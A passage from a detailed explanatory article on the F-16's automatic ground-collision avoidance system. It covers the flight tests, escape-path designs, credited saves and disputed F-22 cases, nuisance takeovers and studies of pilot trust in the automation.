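Sweden's Gripen fighter has a similar automatic system with a different warning. According to Gahan, its visual and audible instruction to start a recovery comes 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before the system takes over. Even an alert pilot needs about 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently, so the later instructions give some pilots too little time. The F-16's chevrons appear earlier without becoming a nuisance, perhaps because they do not instruct the pilot to act.

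A conscious pilot can end an F-16 fly-up at any time, Fabara reports, and can also switch the system off. LeClair and colleagues would require a manual disconnect on civil aircraft too, to protect against dangerous takeovers. However, a disoriented pilot may feel that a correct recovery is wrong and override it. The engineers accepted this risk so that pilots could stop a faulty fly-up.

A takeover without prior permission is a problem for civil regulators, according to the FAA VAIL Project's *Airplane Certification and its Effects on Digital Safety System Design*. Civil regulators' rules give the pilot in command ultimate responsibility for safety, but software that can fly the aircraft without the pilot's explicit consent takes away some of the pilot's authority.

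The F-16 also has a Pilot Activated Recovery System, which takes over when the pilot presses a button, without comparing the jet's path with the terrain. A contributor to The Aviationist was aboard when a pilot used it. Starting at about 20,000 feet, the pilot rolled inverted, entered a 30-degree dive and pressed the button. The computer rolled the jet through 180 degrees and pulled 5 g until the jet was flying straight and level.

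On a second run the pilot began with the nose 30 to 40 degrees above the horizon. The computer controlled the roll and yaw and let the nose drop until the jet was level. Both runs show that the button is useful at heights where Auto-GCAS would not normally react because the ground is far away.

### The qualification flights

Tests of the version meant for production began in 2009 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, on a modified two-seat F-16. According to Skoog, the team wanted to measure how much the navigation, map and autopilot each contributed to the total error, check that recoveries stayed within what a pilot's body can stand, and try the system across the conditions of real missions. The test plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the jet's maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees, upright and inverted flight, and different loads and terrain.

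The testers simulated every run first and approached the ground in steps. Over smooth terrain, the early runs were to leave at least 4 seconds of available reaction time, the time left before a recovery has to start. Runs that recreated crashes then went down to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, unless the crew reached its comfort limit sooner. Control room staff monitored altitude, dive angle, bank and speed and could call off a run. If they did, the pilot squeezed the gun trigger, which in the test aircraft started the pilot-activated recovery, the backup for tests of the automatic system.

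The 1.5-second floor is longer than the 0.25 to 0.8 seconds at which the finished system acts. The testers probably enlarged the buffers so that the software took over early. If the later flights kept to this plan, the evidence for the final fraction of a second comes from simulations that the flights had confirmed only at safer margins. This is a sensible way to protect test crews, but it means the case for the system depends partly on the accuracy of the simulations.

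The 103rd flight completed this phase of testing, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the flight passed over Death Valley and the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada. Shapiro's count of 1,670 recoveries is consistent with the "more than 1,600" over 141 flight hours in Defense Update's *Air Force Research Lab Completes Ground Collision Avoidance Flight Tests*. Fabara's higher figure may include recoveries from other flights. By Shapiro's count, the jet flew a recovery about every five minutes.

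Even 1,670 recoveries without a failure would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of about 1 in 560. That figure holds only if the tests resembled real emergencies, and they differed in at least one way, because the crews were awake, expected the fly-up and had set it up carefully. The flights are strong evidence that the jet can carry out the manoeuvre, but weaker evidence of how often the software would stand down in a real emergency because its data had failed a check.

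### Choosing among several escapes

A single manoeuvre is enough for the F-16 because its engine is powerful for its weight, so it can nearly always escape upwards, which a transport often cannot do. Gahan describes a C-130H that took off at night from Jackson, Wyoming, in 1996 and hit a mountain 500 feet below the ridge while still climbing. All nine people aboard died. Gahan calculates that raising the nose another 3.3 degrees for the last 30 seconds would have cleared the ridge. A loaded transport that is already climbing may be unable to sustain another 3.3 degrees, and then only a turn can save it.

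Software for such aircraft has to compare several escapes and look much further ahead. NASA first tried this on a small drone, which Trombetta describes in detail. The drone had the same three escapes as the light-aircraft software that the FAA later evaluated, and its program ran on an Android phone. To fit the world's terrain on the phone, engineers compressed 400 gigabytes of elevation data to 170 megabytes, partly by covering large areas of similar ground with a single sloping tile.

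Trombetta then flight-tested versions with three and five paths on a Learjet that stood in for a heavy aircraft. The three-path version had a straight climb and a level turn to each side, and the five-path version added two climbing turns. Trombetta used mathematically optimal escapes as a benchmark, though computers could not calculate them fast enough for use in flight. Trombetta concluded that three paths are enough if all three climb.

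The result was limited because Trombetta's software calculated escape paths for an aircraft in straight and level flight at a fixed speed. If the Learjet was turning or diving at the start, its real path would differ from the predicted one.

Gahan's later system removed that restriction by using the aircraft's current motion to predict each escape. It calculated five paths, each 30 seconds long, up to 12.5 times a second. It took over when all five came within 200 feet of the mapped terrain, and flew the one with the longest time to impact. Gahan compared the ideal system to a "nervous yet aggressive" copilot, who worries about the terrain constantly but takes the controls only at the last moment.

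This design differs from the F-16's in two ways. It used the same control rules to predict the escape and to fly it, which should reduce the mismatch between the two that the F-16 engineers allowed for with their half-second delay. The software also kept comparing all five paths after it took over, so it could switch from a turn to a climb partway through an escape.

In the flight tests, the system cleared the terrain in every case at its fastest rate of calculation, and it showed no tendency towards nuisance activations. Its 30-second predictions were less accurate than the team had required, but frequent recalculation made up for this. But the Learjet flew at a safe height and avoided simulated terrain, so the tests did not measure errors in the map or in navigation. Its automatic throttle also could not hold consistent settings, so the test pilot had to add power by hand, which an unconscious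 pilot could not do.

The system also handed back control differently. As soon as one of the five paths reopened, the autopilot rolled the wings level, aimed for level flight and returned control to the pilot. The test pilots rated this favourably, but it means that a pilot may regain control with only one path open and have to rely on the software to take over again if that path closes.

Other aircraft are harder to avoid than the ground because they move. Auto-GCAS uses data only on its own jet and the ground, so a fly-up could steer the jet into another fighter overhead. The Air Force Research Laboratory therefore developed a companion system to prevent mid-air collisions during training, according to Air Force Magazine. The jets exchange data through pods they already carry for recording exercises, and their computers select compatible manoeuvres from a set of nine. Seven combine a roll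 with a pull, and one pushes the nose down. The last, called "maintain", locks the pilot out of the controls until the danger has passed. This gives the pilot less control than the ground system, which lets the pilot end a fly-up at any time.

Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that the laboratory has since combined the two into the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System. The engineers had to make sure that avoiding another jet did not cause a crash into the ground and that a fly-up did not cause a collision with another jet, so they had to decide which command prevails when the two conflict. The FAA VAIL Project recommends instead that each safety system on civil aircraft perform a single task, because the work of checking software grows exponentially with its complexity.

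## The record in service: credited saves, missed crashes and false takeovers

The crews who tested Auto-GCAS were awake and expected each fly-up. In service, the software takes over from pilots who have fainted, lost track of the horizon or looked away for too long. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system on its *Auto GCAS* page with 12 saves since late 2014, covering 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, so one of the jets must have had two pilots aboard. Tal Galaor, who heads the company's Israeli arm, gave the same figures as a minimum at a conference in Israel, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026).

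A save is an event in which investigators conclude that the aircraft would have crashed without Auto-GCAS. Every count of saves therefore depends on judgements about what the pilot would have done in the next few seconds. The judgement is fairly easy for some events, but the Air Force and the manufacturer disagree about others.

### Three pilots who fainted

The student saved over Arizona on 5 May 2016 was a trainee from an allied country with the call sign Ocho. Thuloweit reports his recollection of the flight in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. Under heavy acceleration, most pilots' field of view narrows gradually before they faint, which gives them a chance to ease off. Ocho had always had that warning before, but this time he had none. He rolled into a turn with his eyes on his instructor's jet, and the next thing he remembered was waking to the instructor's calls of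 "recover". After about a second of confusion he saw the ground coming and pulled, but the software had already started the recovery.

Two more F-16 pilots fainted over the Nevada Test and Training Range in 2020. On 23 January one lost consciousness at 15,800 feet, and the software took over about 2,600 feet above the ground. On 16 July another fainted at 17,000 feet, and the fly-up began at about 4,000 feet. The Air Force Safety Center supplied these figures for Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*.

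The Safety Center gave no speeds, but the heights are plausible. In the 45-degree dive worked out earlier, at about 525 knots, the software takes over between 2,600 and 2,900 feet. By the same calculation, it takes over between 4,000 and 4,400 feet in a 60-degree dive at that speed. The July pilot was therefore probably diving more steeply or faster than the January pilot.

All three pilots woke up and helped with the recovery, so they might conceivably have saved themselves. The Safety Center concluded that the two in Nevada would have acted too late.

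The timing supports that conclusion. The F-16 system acts less than a second before its own 5 g recovery would come too late, and in the 45-degree dive, pulling 7 g instead would give the pilot roughly one more second. A pilot who woke just as the fly-up began would have had one to two seconds to understand the situation, roll upright and pull very hard. Ocho was confused for about half that time, and even a fully aware pilot needs more than the full interval to start a recovery reliably.

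A crash on the same range in 2018 shows that a pilot who regains consciousness late in a dive may still hit the ground. On 4 April, a pilot with the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, fainted during a descending half-loop. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* uses the jet's data recorder to trace the dive second by second. The pilot had flown upside down for about 22 seconds, which pushes blood towards the head and leaves the body less able to tolerate the opposite load. He then pulled 8.56 g and passed out.

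The pilot stopped moving the controls about 3,500 feet above the ground, with the nose 68 degrees below the horizon and the jet descending at 640 feet per second. The investigators found that no safe recovery from a dive that steep was possible below 2,300 feet, and the jet passed that height in less than two seconds. The pilot was fully incapacitated for about five seconds, half the average blackout in the centrifuge tests. He then added power and pulled back on the stick, but the jet was about 400 feet up and hit the ground a second later.

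The pilots in Arizona and Nevada fainted at much higher altitudes and had more time to recover, which helps explain why they were waking when the software acted.

The Safety Center told Popular Science of eight faints in fighters and trainers in fiscal year 2020, and the software took over in only the two Nevada cases. None of the eight hurt a pilot or damaged an aircraft. There had been 12 faints the year before. After a faint, the software takes over only if the jet is about to hit the ground, so the low share of takeovers does not cast doubt on the two saves. But for the same reason, nobody can estimate the number of lives saved by counting faints.

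### The F-22 and the saves in dispute

The F-22's version of the system, unlike those of the F-16 and F-35, acts at an altitude the pilot sets in advance. Lockheed calls this floor a "line in the sky".

Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* made three F-22 events public in 2022. In one, in June 2020, a pilot from a base in Anchorage was flying in cloud and concentrating on a cockpit display when the jet rolled to 135 degrees, most of the way to upside down, and its nose dropped. The jet was flying at about 600 mph when the software began a fly-up at 13,520 feet above sea level. By the end of the recovery it was about 2,600 feet above the ground.

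On 2 March 2021 another pilot was practising dogfighting over the Pacific and lost sight of the other aircraft. While searching for it, the pilot let the jet accelerate towards the water. The software took over at 4,520 feet, with the nose 42 degrees down and the speed at about 800 mph. The jet got as low as 1,730 feet.

In the earliest event, over the Gulf of Mexico on 6 December 2016, a disoriented pilot had not noticed that the jet was descending. An alarm sounded at 1,540 feet, and the pilot pulled out by hand at 1,430 feet without the software taking control.

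The Air Force Safety Center and the F-22 programme office reviewed all three events and count them all as saves. Lockheed, the manufacturer, counts only the one in Alaska, although a higher count would reflect better on it. It says it is following guidance from the Pentagon's safety department, which also examined the three events. The disagreement is therefore partly between two offices of the Defense Department.

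The offices had less data than they would have had for an F-16. When the software takes over in an F-16, Lockheed normally analyses data that the algorithm has stored on board. The F-22 version provides little such data, and Lockheed said it could not do its usual analysis. The Pentagon's safety department relied on the data available in the event reports and on interviews with the pilots. The Air Force had filed these as Class E reports, the category for events that do too little damage to count as accidents but might help prevent one.

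Interviews are weak evidence of what would have happened without the takeover. A pilot who was disoriented can describe what the jet seemed to be doing, but can only guess how soon they would have noticed the mistake.

The fixed floor also makes F-22 takeovers harder to interpret. The F-16's system takes over only when its best automatic recovery is about to become impossible, so a takeover is strong evidence that a crash was close. The F-22's system takes over when the jet is about to go below a height the pilot chose, which might be far above the ground. The Safety Center acknowledges that the F-22 version leaves more room for interpretation.

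Dividing each jet's lowest published height by its published rate of descent gives a rough estimate of how much later the recovery could have started without the jet hitting the surface.

| Event | Alarm or takeover | Lowest point | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Mexico, 2016 | Alarm at 1,540 feet | 1,430 feet | About 9 seconds |
| Alaska, 2020 | Takeover at 13,520 feet above sea level | About 2,600 feet above the ground | At least 3 seconds |
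| Pacific, 2021 | Takeover at 4,520 feet | 1,730 feet | About 2 seconds |

The Alaska figure is a minimum because the dive angle is unknown. It assumes the jet was heading straight down at 600 mph, and any shallower dive would have left more time.

All three pilots had more time left than an F-16 pilot has when the software takes over. Even the Pacific takeover was early by the 1.5-second standard of the 1997 tests. That pilot was conscious and might have looked back at the instruments within 2 seconds, but might equally have taken longer while absorbed in finding another aircraft, and at 800 mph a slow reaction would have been fatal.

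The Alaska incident is easier to accept as a save, although the pilot had more time. The pilot was in cloud, unable to see the ground, and didn't know the aircraft was almost upside down. Pulling back on the stick, the natural way to climb, would have steepened the dive.

The 2016 event is the weakest of the three. At the indicated rate of 9,400 feet per minute, the jet was almost 10 seconds from the water when the alarm sounded. It then lost only 110 feet, which at that rate would take 0.7 seconds. No pilot can hear an alarm, react and level off that quickly, so either the descent was already slowing or the indicated rate was out of date. The Safety Center called it a save because the pilot would probably have flown below the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water, but flying below the floor is not a crash.

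Even if the alarm did save that pilot, the save counts as a success for a warning rather than for machine takeover. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) confuses the two in its introduction, which states that the system took over in all three events. The article later explains that the pilot recovered alone in 2016.

### What the totals can and cannot show

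The number of credited saves grew quickly at first. In an August 2016 article by Thuloweit, the commander of the squadron that had tested the system said it had saved four pilots, in training and in combat. By July 2020, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, it had saved 11 pilots and 10 aircraft.

Later totals are hard to reconcile. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, which would fit the earlier F-16 total plus the Alaska F-22. In April 2022, The Aviationist reported saves of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Popular Science reported that spring that Lockheed credited the software with saving 11 pilots in F-16s and one in an F-22. The Aviationist may have included the F-22 in its F-16 figure, since 11 pilots could not have been flying 12 F-16s. Lockheed's current total of 12 aircraft counts only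 F-16s, if the label on its page is right.

On that reading, the system saved 10 F-16s in its first six years and only two in the next six. At the earlier pace there would have been about 11 more. A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance. The Air Force may be flying its F-16s less, or pilots may be getting into trouble less often. Or Lockheed may not have kept the total up to date, since its page still describes the first F-35 installations, planned for June 2019, as upcoming. It is safest to treat the figures as minimums, as Galaor does by writing "at least".

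Lockheed's total of 12 jets and 13 pilots saved in 12 years is a minimum, but it still compares well with the Air Force's forecast of 14 jets and 10 lives saved over the fleet's remaining life. The number of jets is the fairer comparison, because Lockheed's total includes everyone on board, while the forecast presumably excluded pilots who would have ejected.

Crash rates would be better evidence, because they do not depend on anyone's view of what a pilot would have done. If Auto-GCAS works, jets that have it should hit the ground less often per flying hour than they did before it was installed. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory, says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the Air Force's Block 40 and 50 F-16s, the versions that received it first, but the laboratory published no rates with his statement.

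The 34 F-16 mishaps of this kind between 1992 and 2004 are not a proper baseline either, because they came from the whole fleet, including older jets that had to wait for the system. A fair comparison would need flying hours for both periods, broken down by aircraft version.

The laboratory also states that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98 percent of such crashes, but its page does not explain the figure. The service record is too short to test it. If the system had faced exactly 12 dives that would have ended in a crash and had prevented all 12, its true success rate could still be as low as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is at least 98 percent would take about 150 saves without a miss. The 98 percent figure must come from somewhere else, most likely simulations or a review of old accidents.

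### Crashes that no fly-up prevented

A complete safety record would list both the saves and the crashes of jets that had Auto-GCAS, with the reason the system did not help in each crash. A crash counts as a miss only if the jet had the system, the pilot had left it on, and the aircraft could have flown the recovery.

The 2018 Thunderbirds crash, in which a healthy F-16 dived into flat desert with an unconscious pilot, cannot count as a miss for Auto-GCAS because the investigators' account does not establish whether the jet had the system or whether the pilot had switched it off for the display. Auto-GCAS does not appear in their description of the flight and the jet's systems, or in their list of abbreviations.

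Judging by the recorded figures, the dive would have been difficult for the software to handle. By the formula used earlier, a 5 g pull from that dive takes about 2,300 feet, the same as the investigators' limit. Rolling the wings level could add up to 640 feet. A fly-up would have had to begin between 0.8 and 1.9 seconds after the pilot fainted. A display routine flown this low leaves very little margin between a takeover that interrupts a normal manoeuvre and one that comes too late.

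Auto-GCAS could not have prevented some other crashes. An F-16 from Kunsan Air Base in South Korea crashed into the Yellow Sea on 31 January 2024, and Pacific Air Forces' *Investigation results released after Kunsan 2024 F-16 aircraft mishap* attributes the loss to a hardware failure that stalled the engine. The pilot tried several times to restart it and then ejected. Auto-GCAS can trade speed for height, but it cannot replace lost engine thrust.

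Another F-16 from the same base crashed on 6 May 2023. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after take-off, in rain and thick cloud. Pilots are especially prone to disorientation in such weather, but the aircraft was malfunctioning, so the crash does not count as controlled flight into terrain. It also points to a weakness in the system, because a fault that deprives the pilot of instruments may also deprive the software of reliable data. Under the "do no harm" rule, the software would then have to not intervene when the pilot most needed help.

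The clearest cases of preventable crashes involve jets that did not have the system. In 2001, Maj. Aaron George, a test pilot at Edwards Air Force Base, and the photographer Judson Brohmer died when their jet, which lacked it, flew into the ground. By then, the AFTI/F-16 had been flying for three years with a version that covered the full range of flight. When Ocho met the testers in an auditorium named after George, the squadron's commander told the audience that a fly-up could have saved both men.

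The record shows that Auto-GCAS often works, but its failure rate is unknown because the Air Force and Lockheed publish a running total of saves and no matching total of misses. Price's statement suggests that misses on the newer F-16s are rare, and if an equipped jet flew into a mountain with its pilot unconscious, the crash would be hard to keep quiet.

### Takeovers that nobody needed

Even less is public about false takeovers. Thuloweit mentions that in 2016 the test squadron at Edwards was also testing fixes for Auto-GCAS problems "found in the field", but he does not describe the problems. They may have included needless fly-ups, failures to act or something unrelated to either.

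The military's data collection probably hides most nuisance activations. A save attracts attention because a pilot nearly died, and several offices may then review it. After a needless fly-up, the pilot cancels the manoeuvre or waits a few seconds, then flies home and perhaps complains to the squadron. There may be no investigation, since nothing was damaged.

Even a low rate of needless takeovers would add up across a fleet. LeClair and colleagues proposed a limit of one nuisance activation per 1,000 flight hours for civil aircraft in cruise. At that rate, 600 F-16s flying 200 hours a year each would have 120 needless takeovers a year, compared with an average of about one save. The real rate could be much higher, because fighters spend more of their time in steep dives and close to the ground than a light aircraft in cruise, or much lower, because the F-16 system waits much longer before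 it acts.

The system may be worthwhile despite this ratio, because a false fly-up at a safe height wastes a few seconds and perhaps a practice attack, while a crash it fails to prevent kills the pilot and destroys the jet. A false takeover would be more serious if it flew a jet into another aircraft or interrupted an attack in combat. Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed appears to have publicly blamed a crash on a fly-up.

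The 2021 takeover of an F-22 over the Pacific falls between a save and a nuisance. The system intervened earlier than an alert pilot would have wanted, but this pilot was unaware of the danger.

### Which aircraft have it

The Safety Center told Popular Science that by 2022 all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s had some version of the system. The F-16 share matches Lockheed's figure of more than 600 Block 40 and 50 jets, with about 300 older ones still to be equipped.

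Engineers designed a hybrid computer, with digital cards that could run Auto-GCAS, to replace the analogue flight control computers in older F-16s. The squadron at Edwards was working on it in 2016. Lockheed expected the older jets to receive the system in 2020, but by 2021 the Safety Center was forecasting early 2022. Pilots of these jets faced the same danger but flew without the protection for more than seven years after the first installations.

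The system also needs upkeep after installation. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* shows an avionics technician working on its components at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico in March 2026.

Lockheed finished integrating and flight-testing the system on the F-35 in 2018, and the Air Force began using it in 2019. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* describes the system prompting the pilot and then taking over, as it does in the F-16. The F-35 programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet, which Lockheed puts at more than 3,200 aircraft worldwide. Lockheed's published total of saves does not yet include an F-35.

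Automatic protection against mid-air collisions has been slower to enter service. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety, whose investigation Congress had ordered, recommended giving higher priority to systems that avoid both the ground and other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory showed in 2017 flight tests that its combined system worked, but the data link it used was unsuitable for regular service. Ahead of further tests planned for 2022, the laboratory still lacked an encrypted link fast enough for jets to exchange their positions. A pilot with automatic protection against hitting the ground may therefore have none against hitting a wingman, although mid-air collisions account for about 24 percent of F-16 losses.

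The U.S. Navy will follow the Air Force and install Auto-GCAS on its F/A-18E/F Super Hornet fighters and on the EA-18 Growler, an electronic-warfare aircraft based on the Super Hornet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Israel is the latest foreign customer. Its defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to put the system on the air force's F-16s, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported on 2 December 2026. Lockheed will supply the system, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026), and installation should begin soon, according to NEWSru.co.il. Galaor announced the deal at the conference where she gave the totals for pilots and jets saved. The system has been in American service for 12 years, and Israel has a list of saves to judge it by, but there is no public list of failures.

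## What pilots thought of a jet that takes the controls

Auto-GCAS protects only the pilots who trust it enough to leave it on. But a pilot who trusts it too much might dive lower or watch the ground less. Researchers use the term "disuse" for rejecting automation that would help, and "misuse" for relying on automation to do something its designers did not intend.

Joseph Lyons, an Air Force Research Laboratory psychologist who took part in most of the research on this subject, said in Air University's *Performance Wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots initially "did not really like" a system that takes full control of their aircraft. *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017) described "fierce resistance" from pilots. But *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) described trust among F-16 pilots as "very high and universal" by the last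 year of a field study from 2015 to 2018.

### Test pilots and engineers before the system entered service

The earliest studies were of people who had worked on the system. Koltai and colleagues planned two-hour interviews with 15 test pilots, but the pilots were too busy, so the team used an online questionnaire and a shorter interview. The researchers also watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences and meals to learn how they talked and what they valued. The pilots were 28 to 65 years old, all white and born in the United States, and all but one were men. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers on the same project and interviewed 12 of them.

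When asked for the highest level of automation they would accept, 65 percent of the test pilots and 80 percent of the engineers chose level 7, at which the computer acts and then tells the human. The groups were so small that this gap amounts to about two people and means little. The system already worked at level 7, so most of these people were endorsing a design they had helped develop or test.

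The engineers also guessed what the pilots would answer. Their most common guess was level 7, the answer most pilots gave, but only 46 percent of the engineers chose it. Niedober and colleagues take this as a sign that the engineers understood the pilots' needs, which is generous given how many guessed wrong.

The researchers then asked both groups to plot their trust in the system against its capability on a graph. A diagonal line showed where the two would be equal, so a mark above it meant too much trust and a mark below it too little. The 11 pilots who completed the graph tended to start below the line and move towards it with experience, but ended slightly short of it. The engineers followed the same pattern.

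Koltai and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to "healthy skepticism", which is part of a test pilot's training. But the pilots supplied both values on the graph, so it shows only that their trust matched their beliefs about the system, not that those beliefs were correct. If a pilot overestimated the system's capability and trusted it accordingly, the pilot's mark would still fall exactly on the line.

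### Why pilots resisted

Fighter pilots train to rely on themselves and to make life-or-death decisions quickly, so Koltai and colleagues expected them to dislike giving up the controls. But the interviews also revealed a harsher attitude, expressed in the saying "CFIT weeds out the weak" (CFIT stands for controlled flight into terrain). Some decision makers still believed that good pilots don't crash and therefore don't need such a system.

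The evidence shows that skilled pilots also faint and become disoriented, which contradicts this belief. The belief persists more easily because most pilots never come close to such a crash and can attribute their record to skill.

A milder view was common among the test pilots, several of whom said Auto-GCAS would help their colleagues but that they would not need it themselves. Koltai and colleagues link this to the supreme confidence that pilots need in combat, and warn that it could lead them to switch the system off.

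The attitude also affected funding, because combat systems often have a higher priority than safety systems. The programme's advocates therefore presented Auto-GCAS to both decision makers and pilots as improving combat performance as well as safety. Test pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot introduced it than if a manager or engineer did.

Selling the system this way was politically sensible but risky. Koltai and colleagues list using Auto-GCAS as a combat tool as one way pilots could misuse it, and a pilot who has heard that the system makes a better fighter has some reason to try this.

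Rumours added to the distrust. According to one, the system had failed to prevent a crash, but the aircraft did not have it. Some pilots who believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS had used a different system. Koltai and colleagues blame the military's many similar acronyms, the long development and possibly the system's opponents.

Test pilots often attributed differences in acceptance to age, contrasting an older generation that flew by feel with a younger "Nintendo" generation at ease with automation. A few thought that pilots from countries with strict hierarchies or centralised ground control would accept the system more readily. The researchers could not recruit any foreign pilots, so this idea is based only on Americans' impressions of other air forces.

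Brill and colleagues argue that distrust of automation causes deaths. One of their two examples is the 2015 crash of a UH-60M Black Hawk helicopter in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed seven Marines and four members of the Louisiana National Guard. The crew became disoriented in fog at night shortly after take-off. They had set up the automatic hover, which takes over only when the crew engages it, but they engaged it far too late.

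Their other example is the long delay before Auto-GCAS entered service. Pilots' resistance probably contributed, but so did the shortage of money and the faulty analysis of accident data. Brill and colleagues warn that automation can make pilots complacent and erode their skills, and they do not recommend it everywhere.

### Three years in the squadrons

Test pilots could not show how squadron pilots would react to the system. According to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, the researchers planned to visit F-16 bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, along with several Air National Guard units. They sampled about 500 F-16 pilots over three years. Lyons summarises the results as follows.

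| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them uncertain about it. Some units flew with it switched off. Others turned it off for formation flights and battle damage checks, in which one pilot flies close to another jet to inspect it. Lyons does not say why, but the pilots probably wanted to avoid a fly-up into the other jet.

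Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, give a more favourable account of the same year, concluding from the interviews that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. The two accounts are compatible, because moderate trust is appropriate for a new system that still makes errors. Pilots often blamed these errors on hardware problems, so they could keep trusting the system's design.

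One of two analyses of the survey of 142 pilots looked for what predicted a pilot's trust in the system. The predictors included the pilot's views of its benefits and performance, and the expectation that machines perform almost flawlessly, which psychologists call a perfect automation schema. Part of a pilot's trust therefore came from attitudes to machines in general.

The other analysis, *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), applied the technology acceptance model, a standard theory of why people adopt new tools. In this model, people who find a tool easy to use are more likely to consider it useful, and people who consider it useful are more likely to use it. Among the F-16 pilots, perceived ease of use was moderately related to perceived usefulness, which was strongly related to use. Ease probably mattered less because pilots do not have to operate Auto-GCAS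 in flight.

Neither analysis can show cause and effect, because all the answers came from a single questionnaire. A pilot who had already decided to leave the system on might call it useful to justify the choice. Only about 12 percent of the 142 pilots, or roughly 17, had experienced a takeover. The rest judged the system by its reputation, its displays and what they had learned about it.

By the third year, the pilots' curriculum included instruction on Auto-GCAS, and they understood the system much better. Their trust plausibly rose over the three years, but Lyons gives descriptions instead of scores, so the size of the rise is unknown. Participation in the survey also fell by almost half. If sceptical pilots were more likely to stop responding, trust would appear to rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

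The activation rates are also valuable because very little else is public about how often the system takes over in service. Lyons does not define the rate, but it is probably the share of pilots who had ever experienced a takeover, since it is close to the 12 percent in the first survey. In the third year that would be about 26 of the pilots surveyed, or 35 of those interviewed.

By July 2020, the Air Force Research Laboratory had credited the system with saving 11 pilots. Even if all 11 answered the third-year survey, about 15 other respondents had experienced a takeover that did not count as a save. Most takeovers in service are therefore missing from the count of saves. Some of the uncounted takeovers may have prevented crashes but were never investigated, and others were probably premature.

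### What built trust

Lyons and colleagues found that the main reason their 15 test pilots gave for trusting the system was its freedom from false alarms, ahead of its reliability. These were probably the same pilots Koltai and colleagues interviewed, since the two papers come from one project and share most of their authors. The second paper therefore adds detail but not independent support.

Squadron pilots were more tolerant. In the first year of the field study, Ho and colleagues were surprised to find that takeovers did not harm the system's reputation among pilots. In the second year, pilots grew more worried about a new source of nuisance activations, yet their trust in the system still rose. Lyons suggests that they put up with the problem because they understood it, could predict it and could do something about it. By the third year they also knew a fix was coming.

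It also helped that the fly-up resembles what pilots learn to do themselves. Squadron pilots could get used to the manoeuvre by using the Pilot Activated Recovery System. By the second year they were told to use it in training, and by the third some were using it on operations. A pilot who had deliberately started several of these recoveries was less likely to be alarmed when the software started one.

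The chevrons made the system more predictable, and squadron pilots liked them from the first year. Test pilots disagreed about them, mostly because they feared the chevrons would affect how other pilots flew.

Personal respect mattered most among the people who built and tested the system. Most of the test pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers and considered them competent. Some said this made them trust Auto-GCAS before they had flown it. The engineers felt responsible for the test pilots' lives and tried to make up for not flying themselves by being meticulous with data. Squadron pilots mostly had no such relationship with the engineers, but the test community's good reputation reassured them.

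News of saves had the widest effect. An early save raised trust in the first year, and Lyons calls the cockpit video of a student's rescue the tipping point of the second year. By the third year the video was "kind of legendary" among pilots. It was probably the most vivid evidence available to those who had never experienced a takeover.

A video of a save is persuasive partly because it shows that the system can work, but not how often it fails or interrupts a pilot who is in no danger. The field researchers later advised the military to also show pilots videos of failures, because a video can create strong trust in people with little experience of a system.

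A recent U.S. Army experiment makes the pilots' acceptance of Auto-GCAS look more surprising. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 Army aviators did several computer tasks at once while software estimated their workload. In some of each aviator's four sessions the automation took over by force, and in others it took over only when the aviator chose. The display either showed the automation's status and reasons or hid them.

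How control passed to the automation had a large effect on trust. When aviators handed over control voluntarily, they relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking a task the software was already doing. Explaining the automation's behaviour increased workload without significantly raising trust. A forced takeover with an explanatory display produced the worst results overall.

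Auto-GCAS also takes control without consent and shows the pilot what it is about to do. However, it keeps control for only a few seconds, when the only alternative is usually a crash, and its warning is two simple symbols. The aviators in the experiment lost routine work that they could have kept doing. Pilots' tolerance of a forced takeover may therefore depend on how rarely it happens and how obvious the need is, so the F-16 results are a poor guide to automation that steps in often or for debatable reasons.

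### When trust goes too far

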